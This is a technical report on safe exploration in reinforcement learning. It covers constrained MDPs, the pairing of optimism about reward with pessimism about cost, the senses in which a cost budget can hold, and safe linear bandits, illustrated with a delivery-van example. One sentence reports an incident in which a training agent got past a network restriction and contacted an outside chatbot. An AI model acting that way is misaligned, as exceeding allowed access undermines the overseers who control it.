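# Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost in safe exploration

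## Safe exploration as a constrained decision problem, and when the constraint must hold

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing too much harm along the way. It is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent may never find good actions if it sticks to familiar ones, but if it tries everything it will eventually try something dangerous. In the usual formal treatment, the agent must maximise reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, within a budget.

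One family of algorithms handles uncertainty about reward and cost in opposite ways. The algorithm assumes that each action has the highest reward consistent with the data, which gives the agent a reason to try actions it knows little about. It also assumes the highest cost consistent with the data, so the agent avoids actions that might be too costly until it has evidence that they are not. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, call this combination "Optimistic Pessimism in the Face of Uncertainty". They took the idea from constrained bandits, which have a single state and a single decision per round.

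### A van, a shortcut and a budget

Consider a delivery van that drives a similar round every day for K days. Each day is an episode, and each round has H = 10 legs, or steps. At the start of a leg, the van is in one of S = 5 districts, or states, and its software picks one of A = 2 actions: the main road or a shortcut. Each leg earns a reward between 0 and 1 for time saved, and incurs a cost of 1 if the van has to brake hard and 0 otherwise. The van's next district is random, with transition probabilities that depend on the current district, the leg and the action. The software starts out knowing none of these rewards, costs or probabilities.

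This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and step. A policy π gives the probability of each action for every district and leg. R(π) is the average total reward a policy earns in a day, and C(π) is its average total cost. With a budget of τ = 3 hard brakings a day, the task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ 3.

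The van's owner already has a strictly safe policy, which is to keep to the main road throughout. It averages 1 hard braking a day. The safety gap ξ is the budget minus this policy's expected cost, so ξ = 3 − 1 = 2. Later comparisons of the algorithms will reuse S = 5, A = 2, H = 10, τ = 3 and ξ = 2, since the algorithms' bounds all depend on these quantities.

Suppose the van passes through the five districts twice in a fixed order, for ten legs in total. Again using invented numbers, the main road gives a reward of 0.5 per leg with a 0.1 probability of hard braking, and the shortcut gives a reward of 1 with a 0.7 probability of hard braking. Taking the main road on all ten legs gives a total reward of 5 and an expected cost of 1. Taking the shortcut on all ten gives a total reward of 10 and an expected cost of 7, which is far over budget.

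Regret is the expected reward of the best safe policy minus that of the policy the agent played, summed over all K days. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than K, so that the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. The usual target is √K growth, where a hundred times as many days bring only ten times the regret. The notation for such a bound is Õ(√K), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a single day's regret can be negative, because a policy that breaks the budget can collect more reward than the best safe one.

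### Solving the problem when the model is known

Suppose for now that the agent knows every reward, cost and transition probability. Without a budget, backward induction would solve the problem. It finds the best action in each district on the last leg, uses the resulting values to choose actions on the ninth leg, and works back to the start. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the best plan from any point onwards does not depend on how the agent got there. The principle fails when there is a budget, because whether the van can take a shortcut on the last leg without exceeding the budget depends on the expected cost of the rest of the policy, including in situations that did not arise today.

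Efroni and colleagues describe two ways round this, both from the established theory of CMDPs. In one, the solver chooses visit frequencies instead of actions. The occupancy measure q(h, s, a) is the probability that on leg h the van is in district s and takes action a. The van's problem has 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 such numbers. A policy's expected reward is the sum of q(h, s, a) times the reward for that leg, district and action, and its expected cost is the same kind of sum, so both are linear in q. For some policy to produce these numbers, they must be nonnegative and match the starting district, and the probability of arriving in a district on one leg must equal the probability of setting out from it on the next. These conditions are also linear, and the budget adds one more linear inequality.

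The problem is therefore a linear program with 100 unknowns, which a standard solver handles at once. There are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic policies, those that never randomise, which is too many to list. In the policy given by the best q, the probability of taking the shortcut in a given district on a given leg is the shortcut's share of the visits to that district on that leg.

For the van, the program only has to choose how many shortcuts to take. Each one adds 0.5 in reward and 0.6 in cost, and taking only the main road leaves 2 units of the budget unused. The answer is 2 / 0.6, or three and a third shortcuts a day, for a total reward of 6.67.

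The other way uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to combine reward and cost into a single objective, R(π) − λ(C(π) − τ), which the agent maximises. The agent loses λ units of reward for each unit of expected cost above the budget τ and gains λ units for each unit below it. For any fixed λ, the budget is no longer a separate condition. Each leg contributes its reward minus λ times its cost, so backward induction works again. The remaining problem is to find the right λ. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent picks the policy and an opponent picks λ. CMDPs have strong duality, which means that the value of the game equals the value of the original constrained problem.

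In the van's case the right multiplier λ is 0.5 / 0.6, or 5/6. At that value the shortcut and the main road are each worth 5/12 per leg. Ten legs plus the budget term (3 × 5/6) come to 6.67, which matches the linear program's answer. But because the two roads are tied, λ does not determine how many legs should use the shortcut. A slightly lower λ makes ten shortcuts optimal, at a cost of 7, and a slightly higher one makes none optimal, at a cost of 1.

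This is why an optimal policy may have to randomise. The van's best deterministic policy takes three shortcuts, costs 2.8 and earns 6.5. A fourth shortcut would raise the cost to 3.4, so to use the full budget of 3 the van must take it with probability one third. Randomising never helps when there is only one quantity to optimise, as *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains, but with two or more it can reach combinations, such as a cost of exactly 3, that no deterministic policy attains. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result of Feinberg and Rothblum that a problem with W constraints has an optimal solution that chooses at random, once at the start, among W + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in a single state. With one constraint, this means a weighted random choice between two policies that differ in one state, such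 as the van's three-shortcut and four-shortcut policies.

The effect also occurs when the constraint is on the variance of the reward instead of the expected cost. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a one-step example with a variance limit of 1/2. Action *a* always gives a reward of 0. Action *b* gives a mean reward of 1 with a variance of 1, so a deterministic policy must choose *a*. A policy that chooses *b* about 29 per cent of the time stays within the limit and has an expected reward of about 0.29.

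### Confidence intervals, optimism and pessimism

A learning agent does not know the model, only averages of what it has seen. How far it should trust them depends on how often it has tried each action, so a confidence interval puts a margin around each average. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical interval for rewards and costs, the average plus or minus √(ln(HSAK/δ) / N), where N counts past visits to the same district, leg and action, and δ is a small failure probability that the designer chooses. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, every true reward and cost lies inside its interval in every episode of training.

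For a van that will drive 10,000 days with δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.43 after 100 visits and 0.09 after 2,500. Twenty-five times the data makes the interval five times narrower. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.43 is not very informative.

Optimism means valuing an action at the favourable end of its confidence interval, and pessimism means valuing it at the unfavourable end. The bonus is the amount the algorithm adds to or subtracts from its estimate to get there. It is largest for the actions the agent has tried least, so optimism about reward draws the agent towards those actions while pessimism about cost holds it back from them. Much of the research in this field is about keeping the agent learning despite this conflict.

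Suppose that the van's software has driven only the main road and has correctly measured its cost at 0.1 per leg. Pessimism adds the margin to each of the ten legs, so the pessimistic total exceeds the budget of 3 until the margin falls to 0.2, which takes about 460 days. During that time the software cannot confirm from its own data that even the main road fits the budget, and it must rely on someone's assurance that the road is safe. This is why algorithms that guarantee safety from the first episode assume a known safe policy. Once the margin falls below 0.2, there is some slack, and the software can begin to take the shortcut with a small probability.

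The figure of 460 days accounts only for uncertainty about cost. Uncertainty about the transitions adds to the problem, because a policy with a low cost under the estimated probabilities may actually send the van more often into the districts where it brakes. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent must therefore assume the worst plausible cost on each leg and add a margin large enough to cover the worst effect that errors in the estimated transitions could have on a policy's total cost. If the margin is too small, the guarantee fails, but if it is too large, the agent stays on the safe policy and loses reward.

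An agent can also be optimistic about cost. It then explores more freely but loses the guarantee that every policy it plays stays within the budget. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the budget constraint is defined.

### Five senses in which a constraint can hold

Researchers have used at least five, and a theorem about one of them may be of little use to someone who needs another.

Final-policy safety, the most permissive requirement, lets the agent do anything during training as long as its final policy has an expected cost within budget. This suits training in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

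Net violation, also called soft, weak or cumulative violation, is the sum of cost minus budget over all training episodes, so a cautious episode can cancel an unsafe one. Strong violation, also called hard violation, sums only the excess from episodes that exceed the budget. Efroni and colleagues bound strong violation for two of their four algorithms and net violation for the other two. They note that a bound on strong violation implies a bound on net violation, but not the reverse.

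Every-episode safety requires all K policies played in training to have expected cost within the budget, which is equivalent to zero strong violation. Every-step safety limits the cost of each step and requires its own algorithms.

In a training run of four episodes, for example, an agent might play policies with expected costs of 4, 2, 4 and 2 against a budget of 3, then output the last policy.

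| Sense | What it looks at | Result for costs 4, 2, 4, 2 and budget 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-policy safety | The policy handed over | Holds, since 2 is within budget |
| Net violation | Sum of cost minus budget | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Strong violation | Sum of the excesses alone | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Every-episode safety | Each policy played | Fails in episodes 1 and 3 |
| Every-step safety, with a limit of 0.3 per step | Each of the ten steps in each episode | Fails, since a total of 4 over ten steps must exceed 0.3 somewhere |

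The requirements are ordered from loosest to strictest, but at the loose end, meeting a stricter one does not guarantee meeting a looser one. If the same costs had come in the order 2, 4, 2, 4, the net violation would still be 0, but the policy handed over would be unsafe.

If the pattern continues for K episodes, the net violation stays at 0 and the strong violation grows to K/2. The pricing method can produce such patterns. An agent that learns the price by trial will set it too low one day and drive ten shortcuts, then set it too high and keep to the main road while the price drifts down again. If one day in three is a shortcut day, the average cost is (7 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 3 and the average reward is (10 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6.67. Net violation and regret are both zero, even though the cost on every third day is more than twice the budget.

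That cycle is idealised, but experiments show the same thing. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) reports the cost and reward of each policy during training, and compares ordinary price-adjusting algorithms with versions that add a regularising term. The ordinary ones could accumulate strong regret, which sums only the positive errors in both reward and cost, in proportion to the number of episodes. The regularised ones did not. The effect occurs only when reward and constraint conflict, since otherwise maximising reward also satisfies the constraint. They usually do conflict in problems where a budget is specified.

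How much this matters depends on whether harm averages out. It does for a monthly fuel budget, where spending less on one day offsets spending more on another. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two cases where it does not. In a power grid, repeated breaches of a limit put mechanical or thermal stress on the equipment. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm, so a light dose later would not make up for an earlier overdose.

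Even strong violation permits some unsafe episodes, as long as their total grows slowly. Only the last two senses protect the training period, which matters because an agent can affect the world before its training ends. OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The theorems on constrained decision problems do not cover such systems, because the theorems assume a cost that the agent can measure at every step and a world that follows the same rules in every episode.

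### Expected cost, failure probability and the word "anytime"

Even every-episode safety limits only a policy's expected cost, so a single run may still exceed the budget. The van's three-shortcut plan has an expected cost of 2.8 and counts as safe, yet the van brakes hard four or more times on about one day in four. On the main road, which has an expected cost of 1, that happens on a little over one day in a hundred.

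Averaging can hide risk that comes from the policy itself, as well as bad luck. Suppose that the van tosses a weighted coin each morning and drives ten shortcuts with probability one third and none otherwise. Its expected cost is exactly 3 every day, so it is safe every day by definition, while a van that follows the fixed three-day cycle is unsafe on every third day. Over a year, pedestrians could hardly tell the two vans apart. Every-episode safety in expectation therefore fits best where harm depends on rates, such as wear or average exposure, and fits badly where the concern is a single bad episode.

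The second qualification is the failure probability. Liu and colleagues seek a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of π in episode k is at most τ for all K episodes. The probability applies to the training run as a whole. If a hundred vans each learned a round of their own with δ = 0.01, the theorem would allow one of them, on average, to play an over-budget policy at some stage, and it would not limit how far that policy exceeded the budget. Making δ smaller increases the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on δ through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the van's intervals by about 12 per cent.

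Authors often use the word "anytime" to describe safety during training, but in different senses. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) use it for a much stricter requirement than a budget on expected cost. The cost incurred so far must stay within the budget at every moment of an episode, with probability 1. They give the example of fuel, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They prove that policies that are optimal under a budget on expected cost can violate this requirement by an arbitrary amount.

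A good policy now also has to remember how much cost it has already incurred, whereas in an ordinary CMDP the current state and step suffice. Randomising is no longer needed, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) is a special case. McMahan and Zhu add the cost so far to the state and allow only actions that cannot exceed the budget, after which any standard learning algorithm can be used. No policy for the van meets the constraint, because every leg carries some chance of a hard braking and a day with four of them is therefore always possible.

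In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) instead use "anytime" to describe the algorithm, meaning that training can be stopped at any point and still return a safe policy. Their method estimates the current policy's reward and cost from a batch of episodes, then makes a small update that keeps the policy within its constraints with a probability above a level set in advance. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) extends the method to data gathered under earlier policies, and its algorithm can also return to safety from an unsafe start. These guarantees come close to safety in every episode, but the probability applies to each update, not to the whole run. A 99 per cent guarantee per update, on its own, ensures only about a 37 per cent chance that 100 updates in a row are all safe.

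In the theory of optimistic and pessimistic exploration, "anytime constraint satisfaction" usually means every-episode safety, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays in training has an expected cost within the budget. This report uses "anytime" in that sense and calls McMahan and Zhu's requirement a realised-cost constraint.

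## OptCMDP: optimism about both reward and cost

Efroni and colleagues designed OptCMDP for an agent that starts without a known safe policy. They assume only that some policy meets the budget, and the agent has to find it. Such an agent cannot be guaranteed to stay within budget from the first episode, so they let it exceed the budget during training but require the total excess to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The stricter alternative at the time was conservative exploration, in which the agent must always do nearly as well as a baseline policy that its designer supplies. It follows the baseline to build up a reserve, then uses the reserve to explore. Efroni and colleagues judge these methods too cautious to perform well in practice.

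At the other extreme, OptCMDP uses the favourable end of every confidence interval, including the one for cost. This shortens the regret proof but also causes the agent to go over budget.

### One day with OptCMDP

At the start of each day, the van's software has confidence intervals for reward and cost, and similar margins around the observed frequency of each next district. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the margin for a transition probability p after n visits is √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n, so it is smaller when p is near 0 or 1. After 100 visits, for example, it is 0.06 for p = 0.5 and 0.02 for p = 0.01.

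Together the margins define a set of plausible CMDPs, one for every combination of rewards, costs and transition probabilities that fits the data. The algorithm jointly chooses a policy and a CMDP from this set to maximize expected reward, subject to the policy's expected cost in that CMDP being at most τ.

Choosing optimistic rewards and costs needs no search. Raising a reward or lowering a cost can never make a policy look worse or push it over budget, so the software uses the top of each reward interval and the bottom of each cost interval. Transition probabilities are harder because they have no single favourable direction. A district may pay well but also involve a lot of hard braking, so whether a higher probability of reaching it is favourable depends on how much of the budget is left.

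Efroni and colleagues handle this with a larger linear program, whose unknowns are z(h, s, a, s′), the probability that on leg h the van is in district s, takes action a and arrives in district s′. Keeping a transition probability within its margin is then a linear condition on z, and the software can compute both the policy and the model from the solution by taking ratios. The van's program grows from 100 unknowns to 500. In general, the number of unknowns grows by a factor of S, so a problem with 1,000 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 20 million unknowns instead of 20,000.

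The van then follows the chosen policy for one day, and the software updates its counts and starts again. On the first day there are no data, and the margins are so wide that every policy appears to fit the budget, so the software may choose one that takes ten shortcuts.

### Why the best safe policy always stays available

Let π* be the best safe policy. With high probability, the true model lies in the plausible set on every day of training. When it does, π* paired with the true model is always a candidate, because π* has a cost of at most τ in the true model and using the bottom of each cost interval can only lower that estimate. The program therefore always has a solution, and since it picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward, that reward is at least R(π*).

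The regret proof relies mainly on that last fact. Nobody can directly measure how far today's policy falls short of π*, because π* is unknown. But the predicted reward is at least R(π*), so the shortfall is at most the predicted reward minus the true reward of today's policy. This difference is the forecast error for the policy that the van is about to drive, and driving it collects the data that reduces the error. If the error on day n is about 1/√n, the errors add up to about 19 over 100 days and 199 over 10,000, which is the √K growth that theorists want.

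The same argument covers cost. The program predicts a cost of at most τ, so any excess over the budget on a given day is at most the true cost minus the predicted cost, which is again a forecasting error. This holds for each day separately, so the proof bounds strong violation, which is the sum of the daily excesses with no offset for days under budget.

The first step of the argument would fail if the algorithm were pessimistic about cost. The van's best policy has an expected cost of exactly 3, so adding any margin to its cost puts it over budget and removes it from the candidates. A pessimistic algorithm therefore needs a different proof that its predicted reward is at least R(π*).

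### Why the agent goes over budget

Suppose an action has an estimated cost of 2.8 ± 0.5 for the day, and the budget is 3. OptCMDP uses the low estimate of 2.3, so it can choose the action even though the true cost could be as high as 3.3. A pessimistic agent uses the high estimate of 3.3 and rules out the action, whose true cost could easily be 2.8.

OptCMDP would also accept an estimate of 3.5 ± 0.5, because the bottom of that interval meets the budget of 3. The true cost would then almost certainly be over budget and could be as high as 4. The worst-case excess is twice the margin, so it shrinks only as fast as the margin does.

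Suppose an action's true cost is 3.2, which is 0.2 over budget, and the agent's estimate is accurate. The agent keeps choosing the action until the margin falls below 0.2, which takes 6.25 times as much data as a margin of 0.5. If the first 100 tries brought the margin down to 0.5, the agent goes over budget another 525 times, which adds 525 × 0.2 = 105 to the strong violation. If the true cost is 2.8 instead, continuing to choose the action does no harm, and the agent ends up with a good action. A purely pessimistic agent would never learn that the action is within budget unless it could mix it with something safer, because the margin shrinks only when the agent tries the action.

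Errors about transitions have the same effect, and they are harder to spot. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, point out that a policy can meet the budget in the optimistic model and exceed it in the real one. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.3 probability, give or take 0.1, of leading to a district with a school, and the next leg has a 0.9 probability of hard braking there and 0.1 elsewhere. The true expected cost of that leg could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.42. If a rewarding policy fits the budget only when this cost is low, OptCMDP will plan with 0.26.

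### Replacing the search over models with bonuses

OptCMDP-bonus replaces the 500-variable program with the ordinary 100-variable one. It plans with a single model, the observed transition frequencies, and accounts for all the uncertainty by adding a bonus to each action's reward and subtracting it from the cost. The bonus is the action's ordinary margin plus H times the sum of its transition margins. The sum is multiplied by H because a wrong guess about the next district can change the rest of the day's total by at most H.

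These bonuses are large. With five equally likely next districts and 100 visits, each transition margin is about 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The five margins sum to 0.25, which becomes 2.5 when multiplied by H, and the ordinary margin adds 0.1. The software therefore subtracts 2.6 from a cost that is at most 1. Even after 10,000 visits the bonus is about 0.2, large enough to make the main road's cost look negative when it is actually 0.1.

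In a problem with no budget, the standard repair is truncation, which replaces any impossible total produced by backward induction with the nearest possible one. Efroni and colleagues could not see how to build truncation into a linear program over visit frequencies, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm can solve the truncated problem. Without truncation, estimated totals can fall as low as −√S·H², or about −224 for the van, even though no real total can be below 0.

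The simpler program makes the part of the bound that does not grow with K much larger. For OptCMDP that part is (√N + H)H²SA, where N is the largest number of next states that any one state and action can lead to. For OptCMDP-bonus, which solves the simpler program, it is S²H⁴A(NH + S). For the van, with N = 5, these come to about 12,000 for OptCMDP and 27.5 million for OptCMDP-bonus.

### The bounds, and why later tables disagree

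For both algorithms, the part of the bound that grows with K is √(SNH⁴K). The bound holds for both regret and strong violation, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in training. Regret here counts only the days on which the van earned less than π* would have, so extra reward from over-budget days cannot offset losses on other days.

Later papers report this result differently. Liu and colleagues list it as H²√(S³AK), while Bura and colleagues and Yu and colleagues list H²√(S²AK). The disagreement comes from N. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they bound N by S²A, which treats it as a count of all possible transitions in the problem. But Efroni and colleagues define N for one state and action at a time, so N is at most S, SN is at most S², and the version with S² is correct.

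The theorem printed by Efroni and colleagues has no factor of A, which looks like a slip. Yu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order H^1.5·√(SAK) for learning without a budget, and it also applies to problems with a budget because the costs might all be zero. With N = S, an upper bound without A would fall below this lower bound once A exceeded HS, which is impossible. The sensible reading is therefore H²√(S²AK).

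For the van, the bound is about 707√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can exceed the budget by more than 7 in a day, so the bound is uninformative until the average it allows falls below 7, after about 10,000 days. With S³ in place of S², that would take about 51,000 days. These are worst-case figures and the real excess may be much smaller, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first year of driving.

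A bound on strong violation limits how often large excesses can happen. If the total violation is at most 1,000, then at most 1,000 policies can exceed the budget by 1 or more during training. The bound does not determine on which days this happens.

### Cheaper variants that put a price on cost

Linear programs take a lot of computation to solve when there are many states, so many practical algorithms instead subtract the cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward. Efroni and colleagues analysed two optimistic algorithms of this kind.

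OptDual-CMDP starts with λ = 0. Each day it uses backward induction to find the policy and plausible model that maximise reward minus λ times cost. It then raises λ if the policy's optimistic cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below, but never below zero. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs even less computation. It evaluates the current policy using bonuses and truncation, which is not a problem here because there is no linear program. It then shifts the policy slightly towards the actions that look better under the current λ, and caps λ so that the estimates stay bounded.

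Both algorithms assume that a strictly safe policy exists, but the agent doesn't need to know it. To set their step sizes, the algorithms need ρ, which is the reward that the strictly safe policy gives up compared with π*, divided by its safety gap. For the van, ρ is 1.67 / 2, or 5/6. With a single budget, the leading terms of the four algorithms compare as follows.

| Algorithm | Work each episode | Regret | Violation | Which violation |
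|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program, about S²AH unknowns | √(SNH⁴K) | √(SNH⁴K) | Strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program, about SAH unknowns | √(SNH⁴K) | √(SNH⁴K) | Strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | Backward induction over plausible models | √(SNH⁴K) + ρH√K | (1 + 1/ρ)√(SNH⁴K) | Net |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Policy evaluation and a small update | √(SNH⁴K) + (1 + ρ)H²√K | (1 + 1/ρ)√(SNH⁴K) + H²√K | Net |

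The bounds look alike, but net violation lets cautious days cancel unsafe ones, and the algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers rely on this. Their rows also use ordinary regret, where extra reward on one day cancels lost reward on another.

The van example shows how the cancelling arises, even if the software already has the correct model and only has to learn λ. In a run of 10,000 days, the step size that Efroni and colleagues prescribe for OptDual-CMDP moves λ by ρ / (H√K), about 0.00083, for each unit of cost above or below the budget. At λ = 0 the van takes ten shortcuts and goes over budget by 4, which raises λ by 0.0033. It takes 250 such days for λ to reach its correct value of 5/6.

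After that, λ stays near 5/6 and the van repeats the three-day cycle of the earlier example, with one day of shortcuts and two on the main road. By day 10,000 the net violation is 1,000, all of it from the first 250 days, while the strong violation is 14,000. Over 40,000 days, with the step size reset for the longer run, the net violation doubles to 2,000, as √K growth predicts, while the strong violation nearly quadruples to about 54,700.

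OptPrimalDual-CMDP can randomise and changes its policy gradually, so it avoids the abrupt switching. But its guarantee covers only net violation, so its cost could still swing more slowly above and below the budget. Yu and colleagues note that other researchers have observed such oscillation in practice.

The price-based algorithms do produce policies that are useful on average. Picking one of the van's 10,000 days at random and driving that day's policy gives an expected cost of 3.1 and an expected reward of about 6.75, both close to those of the best safe policy. That may be good enough for someone who trains in a simulator and can tolerate going slightly over the cost limit.

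Efroni and colleagues attribute the weaker guarantee to the limits of what convex analysis can show about this way of adjusting the Lagrange multipliers, rather than to a loose proof. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible, and later work on regularised multipliers took up that question.

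## Safe linear bandits: the pairing in its simplest form

The regret proof for OptCMDP works because the best safe policy is always among the candidates. An agent that is pessimistic about cost may rule that policy out, so its regret bound needs a different proof. Researchers first found one for bandits, which have one state and one step. In each of K rounds, the agent picks one of A actions and observes a reward and a cost. It has no transitions to learn, so it is uncertain only about rewards and costs.

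For this section, suppose the van makes one trip a day and its software chooses only the route. The reward is the time saved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost is again 1 if the van brakes hard and 0 otherwise, so a route's expected cost is the probability that the van brakes hard on it. The budget is τ = 0.5.

In a linear bandit, each action has d known features. A route's features might be its length, number of junctions and share of residential streets (d = 3). The expected reward and expected cost are each a weighted sum of these features, with separate sets of weights that the agent does not know. Driving one route therefore gives information about other routes with similar features. The ordinary bandit, in which the agent must learn about each action separately, is the special case where each action has its own feature (d = A).

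### Limiting every action or limiting the average

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, require that, with high probability, every action the agent plays has an expected cost within the limit. Their motivating example is a power grid operator who manages customers' demand and must keep the grid within its operating limits while learning how customers respond.

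Safe-LUCB has two phases. The agent starts with a bound on the size of the unknown weights, so it can identify a small set of actions around zero that are safe for any weights within that bound. In the first phase, it plays random actions from this set. In the second, it builds a confidence set for the weights and keeps only the actions that are safe for all weights in the confidence set. Among those, it plays the action with the highest reward possible under any weights in the confidence set. This is optimism about reward within a pessimistic safe set. SafeOpt, an earlier method that also expands a set of safe actions, came with a proof of convergence but no regret bound.

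The right length for the first phase depends on the slack, the part of the limit that the best action leaves unused. If the agent knows that the slack is positive, a first phase of order log K rounds is enough to bring the best action into the safe set, and regret is Õ(√K). If the slack is zero, the best action lies on the boundary of the true safe set, and the agent may never be able to confirm that it is safe. A first phase of M rounds then loses up to about M in reward and leaves an error of about 1/√M in the estimated boundary, which adds about K/√M to the regret over the remaining rounds. The total M + K/√M is smallest when M is of order K^(2/3), so the regret is also of order K^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 with zero slack, compared with 1,000 when the slack is known to be positive.

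Slack is usually zero when a budget matters, because the best policy then uses the whole budget, as the van's did in the ten-leg example. Amani and colleagues left open whether K^(2/3) could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) outlines a change to its algorithm that would reduce the regret in this setting to order √K·log K. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019), Moradipari, Amani and colleagues reached d^(3/2)√K, up to logarithms, with Thompson sampling. This method draws the weights at random from around their estimates instead of choosing the most favourable ones. Moradipari and colleagues argue that the randomness helps the agent enlarge its set of safe actions faster.

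*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) limits the expected cost of the policy instead of the cost of each action. The agent may then take a route with a cost of 0.65 if it takes a lower-cost route often enough. This gives less protection on any single trip, but the agent can earn more reward.

They also assume that the agent has a safe action whose exact cost it knows. The algorithm, OPLB (optimistic pessimistic linear bandit), subtracts the part of each action's cost that follows from this known cost and estimates only the rest. The safe action then has no cost margin, so the agent can always fall back on it. The paper's main new idea is to use a larger bonus for reward than for cost, in place of a separate exploration phase.

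In an ordinary bandit with a single budget, the best policy never needs to mix more than two actions, so the software can check every action and every pair and keep the best. With 100 routes, that means checking 100 single routes and 4,950 pairs.

If the agent knows a safe action but not its cost, Pacchiano and colleagues have it play that action until it has a reliable estimate of the safety gap ξ. This takes between 8·ln(1/δ)/ξ² and 32·ln(1/δ)/ξ² rounds. They set δ = 1/K², so with K = 10,000 and a gap of 0.3 the phase lasts between about 1,600 and 6,500 rounds.

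### When to play the safe policy

In a problem with many steps, the safe policy is a rule for acting in every state and has no single list of features, so the subtraction in OPLB does not work here. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues therefore designed OPLB-SP (for "safe policy"), a bandit algorithm that needs only a safe policy and its gap ξ, in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2025). They use it as a warm-up for OPSE-LCMDP, their algorithm for problems with very many states. They state the constraint as a minimum on a useful quantity, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

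Each policy has an estimated cost and a margin, and with probability at least 1 − δ every true cost lies within its margin in all K rounds. The margin depends on how much the agent has already learned about the actions that the policy uses. For a single action in an ordinary bandit, it shrinks like 1/√n after n plays. In each round, OPLB-SP does one of two things:

1. If the safe policy's own cost margin is above ξ/2, it plays the safe policy.
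2. Otherwise, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

The agent stays within budget because the safe policy does so by assumption, and any other policy the agent plays has a true cost no higher than its pessimistic cost, which is at most τ.

The threshold of ξ/2 guarantees that the second step always has a solution. The safe policy's true cost is at most τ − ξ. Its estimated cost may be too high by one margin, and pessimism adds another, so its pessimistic cost is at most τ − ξ plus two margins. Once the margin is down to ξ/2, this total is at most τ, so the safe policy is a candidate. The test depends on which actions the agent has played, not on the costs it observed. Margins never grow, so these compulsory plays all come at the start of training.

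They are also few. Suppose the van's safe route is the main road, with a cost of 0.2, so ξ = 0.3 and the margin has to fall to 0.15. With two routes, δ = 0.01 and the margin that Pacchiano and colleagues use for an ordinary bandit, that fall takes about 1,400 days if K = 10,000 and about 1,800 days if K = 1,000,000. Training for a hundred times as long adds less than a third to the time on the main road, because K affects the margin only through a logarithm.

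A safe policy that randomises over many actions needs a more general argument. Kitamura and colleagues use the elliptical potential lemma, a standard result for linear bandits. It bounds the sum of the squared margins of each round's action, taken before multiplying by the constant C that sets the confidence level, by about 2d·ln(1 + K/d) over the whole run. Each round in which the safe policy's margin exceeds ξ/2 adds at least ξ²/(4C²) to this sum on average, so the number of such rounds is at most of order dC²·ln(K/δ)/ξ². Since C² grows like d·ln(K/δ), this bound is of order d²/ξ², up to logarithmic factors.

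### When pessimism rules out the best policy

Suppose the van has driven the main road so often that the software's estimates of the road's reward, 0.3, and cost, 0.2, are almost exact. The van has taken a shortcut less often. The shortcut's estimated reward is 0.8 and its estimated cost is 0.45, each plus or minus 0.2. If these estimates are right, the best policy is to take the shortcut every day, which earns 0.8 and stays within the budget of 0.5.

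The shortcut's pessimistic cost is 0.65, so the agent cannot take it every day. The agent can take it with probability α as long as 0.2(1 − α) + 0.65α is at most 0.5, so α can be at most 2/3. With the ordinary bonus of 0.2, the shortcut's optimistic reward is 1.0, and the mixture's is 0.3 × 1/3 + 1.0 × 2/3, or about 0.77. That is less than the best policy's 0.8, so the prediction is no longer optimistic.

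With only these two routes, no harm would follow, because 0.77 is still better than the main road's 0.3. The agent would take the shortcut two days in three and learn more about it. But if there is also a back road with a reward of 0.78 and a cost of 0.5, both known exactly, the agent prefers the back road every day. It never takes the shortcut again, so the shortcut's margin stays at 0.2 and the agent loses 0.02 a day. Over 10,000 days the regret is 200, and it grows in proportion to K instead of √K.

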